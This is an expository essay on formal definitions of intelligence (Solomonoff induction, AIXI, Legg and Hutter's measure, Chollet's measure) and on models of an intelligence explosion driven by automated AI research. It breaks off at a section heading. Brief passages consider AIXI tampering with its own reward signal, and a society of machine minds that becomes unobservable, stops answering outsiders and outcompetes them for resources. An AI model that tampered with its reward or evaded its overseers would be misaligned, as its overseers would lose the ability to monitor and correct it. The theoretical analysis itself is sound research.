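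Many machines produce sequences that start the same way. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the example 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k predicts 10 as the next number, but 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and predicts 58. Most people answer 10 because the first rule is simpler.

Solomonoff outlined a way to quantify this preference in a 1960 report and developed it in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). Every computable explanation of the data is a program for some general-purpose computer, written in 0s and 1s. A program n bits long gets the weight 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. If the program for 2k takes 20 bits and the program for the longer formula takes 40, the first has about a million times the weight of the second. The predictor drops every program whose output contradicts the data, then scores each possible next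 symbol by the total weight of the remaining programs that predict it.

The weight of an n-bit program, 2^(−n), is the chance that a series of coin tosses spells it out. Let M(x) be the chance that the computer's output begins with the sequence x when its input is coin tosses. The probability that y follows x is then M(xy)/M(x).

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion bits, because it has no pattern that would allow a much shorter program. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov reached the idea independently in 1963 and 1964, but Solomonoff had already found it as a by-product of his work on prediction.

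Solomonoff later proved that the method predicts well whenever a computable process generates the data, even a partly random one. Its expected squared errors add up to a finite total over an infinite sequence, and the total is small when the process is simple. Gács and Vitányi imagine a sequence that alternates between the binary digits of pi and random digits. The method eventually predicts the digits of pi with near certainty and gives even odds on the random ones.

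But no computer can carry out the method exactly. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it can't calculate how close its estimate is.

### Adding a choice of action

A predictor only watches, whereas an agent affects what happens next. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to agents in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). His ideal agent, AIXI, takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and then acts again. It chooses each action in three steps:

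1. It considers every program that might be its environment, drops those that contradict its experience so far, and weights the others by 2 to the minus their length.
2. It works out how much future reward each possible plan would bring in each of these environments. A plan can include different responses to different observations.
3. It finds the plan with the highest weighted average reward and takes the first action in it.

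Legg and Hutter describe a game that shows how such an agent would learn. In each round the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the best guess is two, which is right 81 percent of the time. AIXI would work out both the rules and the bias from its results alone.

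*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI more as a formal definition than as an algorithm. No computer can run AIXI, because it relies on the same kind of weights as Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter also designed a version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps per action. This version needs roughly t × 2^l steps per action. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301.

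### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter went through some 70 definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is a sum over all computable environments, each with a positive weight that is larger for simpler environments.

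On this view, an intelligent choice can turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to each of twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but this time the questioner shoots the player for it. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say no and live. Saying yes is still the more intelligent choice, because it does better on average across the environments consistent with the first twelve rounds.

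The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it does well only at chess, which has a small weight. A crude program that records which action has brought the highest reward after each observation scores higher, since it can learn a little in almost any environment. Programs that also remember earlier steps or plan ahead generally score higher still. Legg and Hutter don't know how high a human would score. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specializes in processing information from the human senses.

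The formula also implies that intelligence has a maximum. AIXI attains it by definition, because it chooses its actions to maximize this weighted average. No computer can run AIXI, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. An agent could do this by following a huge table of AIXI's first moves, if someone could supply the table. Since no computable agent reaches the maximum, a better one is always possible, though the improvements must eventually become tiny on this scale.

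### Three environments and two agents

The weights depend on the language in which the programs are written, so the choice of language can change which of two agents is rated more intelligent. Suppose a simple learning program and a program that can only play chess are compared across three environments, the third of which is chess. In language A, the shortest descriptions of the environments take 1, 2 and 3 bits. Language B has a built-in command for chess, and the descriptions take 3, 2 and 1 bits. Because environments with shorter descriptions get more weight, the learning program could score higher in language A and the chess program in language B.

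| Environment | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward | Weight in language A | Weight in language B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the left button every time | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Press left and right alternately | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Win at chess | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

In language A, the learner scores 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.0125, or about 0.66, and the chess program scores about 0.28. In language B, the same learner scores 0.36 and the same chess program scores 0.58. Real descriptions would be much longer, but adding the same number of bits to all of them would not change either ranking.

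Kolmogorov complexity itself depends much less on the language. Switching languages raises K by at most the length of a translator, which can be put in front of each program. That hardly matters for an object whose K is a trillion bits. But the weights are powers of 2, so a translator of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of language could change how agents ranked. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the language was simple, and they found that natural choices of language had little effect on the order of their simple agents.

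### What a bad language can do

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be. They constructed languages that give a very high weight to environments that behave normally while the agent follows a certain rule, but never give a reward again once the agent breaks it. The rule can be any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing. If AIXI starts with such a language, it obeys the rule for as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so, and therefore never discovers that breaking the rule would not end its rewards.

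For example, the rule might be to predict a sequence of bits so that only every third prediction is right. AIXI would follow the rule and be right a third of the time, while someone tossing a coin would be right half the time.

Solomonoff's predictor can recover from a bad choice of language because it observes the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the evidence eventually corrects its predictions. AIXI observes only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never get the evidence it needs to recover.

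The same trick works on the intelligence measure. For any computable agent, there is a language in which it scores close to the maximum, even if it does nothing. An AIXI built for one language can score close to the minimum in another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

One reply is that these languages are contrived, and that a natural one would avoid the problem. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which languages are natural. Markus Müller tried to identify them by comparing how short each language's interpreters for the others can be, but the calculation turned out to have no solution. One could require a language to have a short translation into some standard language, but would then have to justify the choice of standard.

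Another reply is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random, according to how probable it thinks each is, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. This helps the agent escape false beliefs, but if it tests every threat, some will turn out to be real. Exploration doesn't fix the measure of intelligence, because the ranking of agents still depends on the weights given to environments.

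The weights also can't be avoided by calling one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This test worked for a machine that beat the best people at both mathematics and persuasion, but Leike and Hutter prove that it never works across all computable environments. Whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's.

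Recent critics have questioned the formula's weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that the formula assumes success in very different environments can be added up on one scale. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as a basis for the formula. Without Occam's razor, there is no obvious reason to choose these weights over others.

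The formula can still rank agents once everyone has agreed on a language, but the ranking is relative to that language, and agreement on it is not mathematically required. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) is more optimistic, and opens with the belief that the debate about how intelligent AI agents are "can finally come to an end".

### The cost of thinking

Legg and Hutter deliberately defined universal intelligence without regard to how much computation an agent uses. The environment waits for each action, so an agent could think for a century before every move without lowering its score. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would consider the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They would even count an impossibly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent, provided it worked in enough environments.

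This is a reasonable way to use the word, and Legg and Hutter agree that efficiency matters for other purposes. It matters for judging whether an intelligence explosion could happen, because machines that design their successors must use the computers they have, and two designs with the same Υ could differ a billionfold in the computing they need.

Using the measure in practice also requires replacing K with something computable. Legg and Hutter suggested running an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments and using a version of complexity that counts running time as well as length. Legg and Veness addressed the problem of building such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Counting the environment's running time makes the test feasible but doesn't limit the agent's own computation time.

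### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet, who had argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was implausible, proposed a different measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill is a poor guide to intelligence because designers can produce as much of it as they want with built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, which is evidence of a general ability to learn, whereas a chess program's skill may be evidence only of its programmers' intelligence.

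Chollet measures how efficiently a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skills. Leaving out some technical details, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. Prior knowledge and experience count only information that is relevant to the task, as a fraction of the information in the shortest good solution. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the fraction of that solution that a system would still have to work out, given its initial design and the simplest program that succeeds in training.

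Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new game, where value and skill are both 1 and generalization difficulty is 0.5. Both start with prior knowledge of 0.2, but one needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 0.8. The first scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3), or 1, and the second scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. A chess program with all its skill built in scores close to zero, however well it plays, because its play requires almost no generalization.

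The formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly either. Someone also has to choose the tasks and how much weight to give each one. Chollet accepts this. He holds that intelligence only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, and he chose tasks that matter to people. His definition avoids the problem Leike and Hutter found with the weights because it doesn't claim to be universal.

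Chollet also made the amount of computing a system uses an optional part of his definition, but it has turned out to matter. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of visual puzzles that require only the kind of knowledge he thinks people are born with, such as that objects persist. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of AI systems' results on ARC, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than a factor of 1,000. A later version of the test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts a system in an unfamiliar environment and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. Fewer actions usually mean less data and less risk, but a system can still do an enormous amount of computing between actions.

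Tests like these may also be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, not general intelligence. The formula might be too narrow as well. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

A machine could be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition and still score low on Chollet's measure. If it had trained on far more text than anyone could read, it might outdo the best people in every field yet learn less efficiently than a child, and Chollet might then rate it below the child. Bostrom's definition is the better guide to what such a machine could do now, but Chollet's measure may be more useful for judging how it would handle research problems unlike anything in its training. It would need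 to handle such problems to keep improving its successors.

### More speed or more intelligence

Chalmers had argued for an intelligence explosion without defining intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, tried to work out what the explosion would mean if intelligence is defined as universal intelligence. Since Υ has a maximum, it seems at first that intelligence cannot explode. In a world containing only noughts and crosses, players would easily learn perfect play, and after that none could be more intelligent than another. A world of chess would also have a perfect strategy, but it takes so much computing that players could only approach it, not reach it.

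Hutter thought this left the question open. A tiny lead in Υ might be enough to win every contest, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race. Measured on a different scale, intelligence could also rise to infinity instead of approaching a maximum. He also doubted that human intelligence is close to the maximum, though he couldn't rule it out.

Hutter was more confident that speed and intelligence are different. If an agent and its environment both run twice as fast, their interaction stays the same. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, and its decisions should improve. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. Hutter expected the gains to stop eventually in both cases, because an agent can conclude only so much from limited information and a limited mind can use only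 so much of it.

Hutter then imagined a society of minds living as software in a simulated world, with more and more computing power. If all the extra power went into running the whole simulation faster, the inhabitants would notice no change except that the outside world slowed down. At a million times normal speed, they would wait 116 days for an answer that took a person outside ten seconds. If the speed rose fast enough, as in Solomonoff's 1985 model of accelerating research, the inhabitants could live through an endless future in a finite time outside without becoming any more intelligent.

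If the extra computing power went into adding inhabitants, each would remain as intelligent as before. The society as a whole might become more inventive, but Hutter saw no clear link between the number of people who make a decision and how intelligent the decision is. Individuals could become more intelligent if each had more computing power, and he expected competition to push them in that direction.

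If the society kept turning a fixed amount of matter into better computers, people outside it could for a while record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they would see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who can't decode it. If the society instead expanded by turning more matter into computers, outsiders would have to compete with it for resources and would probably lose. Hutter concluded that an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone, inside or outside, being able to observe it.

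That conclusion is too strong for a society that is willing to talk to outsiders. The argument about noise applies to messages between the inhabitants, who have no reason to make them readable, but not to answers meant for people. Outsiders could follow the society's progress by setting harder and harder problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs, and recording which ones it solved. This would work until they ran out of problems hard enough to be informative. They would learn much less about abilities that nobody can check, and nothing if the inhabitants stopped replying.

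Hutter expected competition for computing power to favour agents that act more and more like AIXI, as far as their computers allow. He therefore hoped to learn about a society of such agents by studying AIXI mathematically. He thought, for example, that AIXI would probably kill itself if it had been raised to expect heaven after death. Otherwise, he thought it would probably not tamper with its own reward signal, as people do with drugs, because an early death would deprive it of too much future reward.

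The original theory doesn't fit such a society very well. AIXI considers only environments that a program can generate, and no program can generate a world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they are trying to predict and share it with other agents. AIXI is also restricted to pursuing a reward that comes from outside. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents with other goals, which might care about what happens in the world and not only about their reward.

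## Models of AI that speeds up AI research

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion describe how much research people and machines do and how quickly that research makes computers or software more efficient, so they don't need a measure of intelligence. Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction underlies universal intelligence, published an early model of this kind in 1985.

### Solomonoff's artificial computer scientists

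Solomonoff started from the premise that a certain number of computer scientists could halve the price of computing about every four years. He reasoned that if machines doubled the number of researchers, the price would halve every two years. Ord retells the idea in its simplest form, with machines doing all the research. Each doubling of computer speed then halves the time until the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

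The original version, which Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out, also includes a budget. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

The first equation adds machines as fast as money can buy them. R is annual spending, and R = 1 is enough, at the starting price, to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year. The second equation makes the percentage improvement in computing proportional to the size of the community. With a = 0.173, computing power per dollar doubles every four years as long as c stays at 1. Together the equations give

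dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic, with p = 2. Solomonoff estimated that c would become infinite in 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long. Solving the equation exactly gives 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He took ten thousand such machines to match the world's computer scientists. They would have cost $100 billion in 1985, but only $100 million by 2025 if the price kept halving. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, in which case the community takes more than five years to double. It reaches ten times its original size about fourteen months before the infinity, and a hundred times about six weeks before. Solomonoff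 thought hundredfold growth very likely, and compared the effect to receiving relativity, cars, aeroplanes, rockets, nuclear weapons and computers in a single year.

He did not take the infinity literally. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers kept finding new technologies, and he admitted that expecting this to continue indefinitely was a matter of faith. A more basic weakness is that the model assumes each researcher always produces the same percentage improvement, whereas sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more research.

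### Moravec's equations and Bostrom's ratio

Hans Moravec's model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) leaves out money. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies the speed of computers, V, so that V = e^W. He was thinking of independent inventions. If one invention halves the computing a task needs and another doubles the speed of the circuits, together they make the task four times as fast.

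If people do all the research at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1, and computers improve exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all of it, dW/dt = V, and speed becomes infinite at a definite date. Moravec thought a mixture most realistic, with people working steadily while computers contribute more and more:

dW/dt = 1 + V

This gives dV/dt = V(1 + V), which is almost exponential while V is small and hyperbolic once V is large. The change comes with little warning. V becomes infinite exactly one original doubling time after computers do as much research as people (V = 1). If computer speed originally doubled every two years, that takes two years. Even when computers do only a tenth as much research as people, V is less than seven years from becoming infinite.

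Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger store of it takes longer to search. He tried weaker links and was surprised to find that V = W² still led to infinity in a finite time. V = W gave only exponential growth. He confirmed with equations in 2003 that any power of W above 1 is enough to produce an infinity.

Ray Kurzweil doubted that anyone could justify a power above 1. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil suggested that a network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value is proportional to n log n. This gives doubly exponential growth, which stays finite. Kurzweil's own model stays finite partly because it assumes that resources for computing grow at a fixed rate, regardless of how knowledge grows. Sandberg points out that if more knowledge led to more resources,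 the model would reach infinity too.

On a mailing list in 1999, Hal Finney objected that diminishing returns and poor coordination would stop knowledge from growing in proportion to computing power. Hanson thought the more serious problem was that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. His criticism is fair, but the economists had not settled the matter. Sandberg found that their published models usually avoided explosive growth because the modellers had picked equations that rule it out.

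Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance is more general than any of these models. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same series of reading-group notes as *Superintelligence 5*, distinguishes a "slow takeoff" that lasts decades or centuries from a "fast takeoff" that lasts minutes to days. The ratio is consistent with both, and with any other speed, because recalcitrance can be set to whatever value gives that speed. It becomes a claim about the world only when someone specifies how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

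### The ideas equation

The economist Charles Jones had published an equation that does this in 1995. His subject was economic growth, but most recent models of AI research start from it:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually means the efficiency of software, or how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.
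- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make it only 62 percent faster, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find.

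In Bostrom's terms, L^λ is optimization power and A^(β − 1)/δ is recalcitrance. Solomonoff's second equation is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0.

If the number of human researchers stays the same and β is above 0, percentage growth slows down. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research. The amount of AI labour is the amount of computing, C, multiplied by how efficiently software uses it:

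L = CA

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With C held fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β. Economists usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

| λ | β | r | p | Growth once AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Slows down |
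| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | Steady exponential |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | Speeds up |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Speeds up |

The meaning of r varies between papers. Ord uses the letter for the growth exponent, p. The two quantities are equal when β is 1, and one exceeds 1 exactly when the other does, so confusing them matters only when calculating how fast growth speeds up. Some economists also estimate r from total research spending, which includes equipment. This gives a higher figure than labour alone, and only the labour figure is relevant when the stock of computers is fixed.

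Ord's more basic point is that nothing in the model has to become more intelligent. If A is efficiency, the same computers run ever more copies of a researcher whose intelligence stays the same. He calls this an efficiency explosion or, more exactly, a labour explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter, and presumably would when that was more useful.

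### Estimating the returns to research

If software efficiency and the number of researchers have each grown at a steady percentage rate, r can be estimated from historical data. Under Jones's equation, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. If efficiency doubled every year while the number of researchers doubled every eighteen months, r would be 1.5.

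Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, made this comparison using data from several areas of machine learning and computer science. They used the number of human researchers in each field as a proxy for research effort. They found that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, which implies that r is above 1. They concluded that the first AI systems able to do all AI research might produce far more advanced systems within months, even without new computers.

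Later in 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval is entirely above 1.

These estimates appear in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which has 22 authors, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and worked out what would follow if AI did all the research:

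1. The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β), or A^0.39, so it rises by about 31 percent each time A doubles.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.
3. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of training, this takes about 17 months.

At that point, a year's progress at the present pace would take about five weeks. Software would be more than 360 times as efficient as at the start, so r would have to stay near its historical value over that whole range. If the same series continued, efficiency would become infinite at about 19 months, less than two months later.

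The estimate of 1.40 for λ is suspicious, because λ is at most 1 in Jones's theory. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6. Solomonoff argued in an afterthought to his paper that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share everything they knew, whereas scientists have to talk. That might explain a λ above 1 for machines, but the estimate comes from human researchers. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

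A likelier explanation for the high λ is that the estimates count gains from larger computers as the work of researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and that some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains over older designs in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. With the average figures, r falls below 1 if more than about 28 percent of the measured growth rate came from computing power rather than software.

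Other omissions bias r downwards. Most estimates leave out better tools for AI systems and improvements made after the first stage of training. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to more ordinary researchers, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one. The count of researchers could be wrong in either direction, because Ho and Whitfill counted everyone who had published a paper in a subfield but not people in neighbouring fields who also contributed.

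The equation also becomes unreliable when the amount of labour changes suddenly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. A day's research takes an AI system about 500,000 tokens, so if AI systems were as good as experts and needed no more computing power than today's, these computers could do the work of some 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. With λ = 1.40, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, which is hard to believe when every experiment still has to run on the same computers. The 17-month calculation avoids this problem by starting from today's pace, so it leaves out any initial jump.

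Growth keeps speeding up in this model only if r is above 1, but an initial jump could cause a short period of enormous change even if r is lower. Suppose that β is 1 and λ is 0.7, and that progress becomes ten times as fast when AI takes over the research, then immediately starts to slow. If software efficiency had been doubling every 4.5 months, progress would take about 19 months to return to its old pace. By then software would be more than 2,000 times as efficient, compared with about 20 times if progress had stayed at the old pace throughout.

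### Experiments, data and unautomated work

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that work against the feedback loop. The basic equation includes only the first, diminishing returns, which r measures. The other three are shortages of computing and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a fixed amount of time, such as training runs of three months or more.

Automated AI research needs computing power to run experiments as well as the AI researchers themselves. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least a thousandth as much computing as the largest training run, and that run uses a tenth of a company's computing for the year. The rest is enough for at most 9,000 experiments. A million extra AI researchers could choose these experiments better, but they could not run more of them. More efficient software does not remove the limit by itself, because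 it benefits the large training run and the experiments in the same proportion, whether by reducing the computing they need or by making them more powerful.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this problem in 2025. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and AI systems might find better ways to do this. However, small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale. Companies could help settle the question by publishing how they divide their computing between experiments and AI labour.

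The supply of data may also be a constraint. On present trends, text from the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much of past progress came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took the best-known public training recipe and a public collection of text. They then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

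Part of the improvement in data came from filtering and selection, which AI systems can do, so this result does not show that the feedback loop would fail, but it does affect the estimated timing. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, doubling roughly every 13 months. Starting from that rate, the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate would take about four years. But small public models probably understate progress at the leading companies, because they don't reflect advances that work only at large scale or that the companies keep secret.

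In areas such as mathematics and coding, models can now generate their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. AI research is partly suited to this method, since an AI system can change a program and test whether training gets faster. Biology is much less suited to it, because the test may be an experiment on living cells.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several fields of research that help one another, which makes an explosion easier. Suppose, as a simplified case, that each doubling of research labour eventually brings 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of computing hardware. Neither alone is enough for an explosion, but AI labour depends on the two multiplied together, so it doubles 1.2 times, more than the original doubling. The model also includes an economic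 loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of research in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Tasks that resist automation do not prevent this if AI takes over the other tasks fast enough. The simulation shows that fully automating one field may be enough to produce infinite growth, even when other fields have barely begun to automate. It assumes full automation of software research rather than forecasting it, and nobody has good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

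The favourable results are also not fully independent. Tom Davidson is an author of the 2025 study, the 2026 simulation and the paper by Chan and colleagues, and the estimates of r in the 2025 study and the Chan paper rely mainly on counts of human researchers. No one has yet measured r where AI systems do most of the research.

### Signs of a speed-up in 2026

AI already does much of the work of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Extrapolating the length of the tasks AI systems can complete suggests that by mid-2028 they will be able to complete research projects that take several months.

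Code output overstates how much AI speeds up research. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, lists several studies of this in its *Notes*. In one from March 2026, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests in a popular benchmark. In another, Thomas Kwa considered Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as productive, a large gain but far short of eightfold. Kwa has also built a simple model that predicts 99 percent automation of AI research around 2032.

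Chan and colleagues judge that the gains are not yet large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, but that newer systems are probably getting close. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups had different ideas of how AI research works, so new data might not resolve their disagreement. For example, someone who thinks research depends on a few rare insights can accept every figure about code and still expect progress to level off.

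Recent evidence of faster progress comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. A model's loss measures its prediction error, and a lower loss means that the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Two days later, in an analysis for METR called *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the right continuation rose by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and has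 risen by about 17 percent a year since.

This is surprising under the usual scaling laws, in which each doubling of computing power lowers loss by less than the one before. But two straight lines can show only a single change of pace. An intelligence explosion would require the pace to keep rising, and ten months is a short time in which to see that.

Something other than a feedback loop could also have caused the jump. The forum user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power explain most of the jump. This seems a good explanation for a sudden drop in loss at one company, but it would become less convincing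 if loss kept falling at the new rate long after OpenAI had caught up.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun by another forum writer in 2024, makes a similar argument about an index that combines many tests of AI ability. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from success, could explain both changes, since Anthropic may have scaled it up later than OpenAI did. If help from AI were the main cause, one would expect companies that had already sped up once to speed up again.

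A model's ability can also change without a matching change in its loss, and vice versa. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, and noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers found that OpenAI's loss broke with its trend in 2026 while two capability indexes did not. They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

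The same difficulty affects r. Most estimates define A by how efficiently companies train models, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently the models run. Nobody knows whether research improves both kinds of efficiency at the same rate.

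## When a feedback loop can and cannot reach infinity

In models of automated AI research, progress can become infinite at a specific date. This happens within six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, and the shrinking doubling times that Chan and colleagues calculated add up to about 19 months. Such models usually treat progress as continuous, so each improvement speeds up research as soon as it exists. In August 2026, Ord worked out which continuous equations reach infinity and what changes when improvements take time to build.

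### Adding up the time

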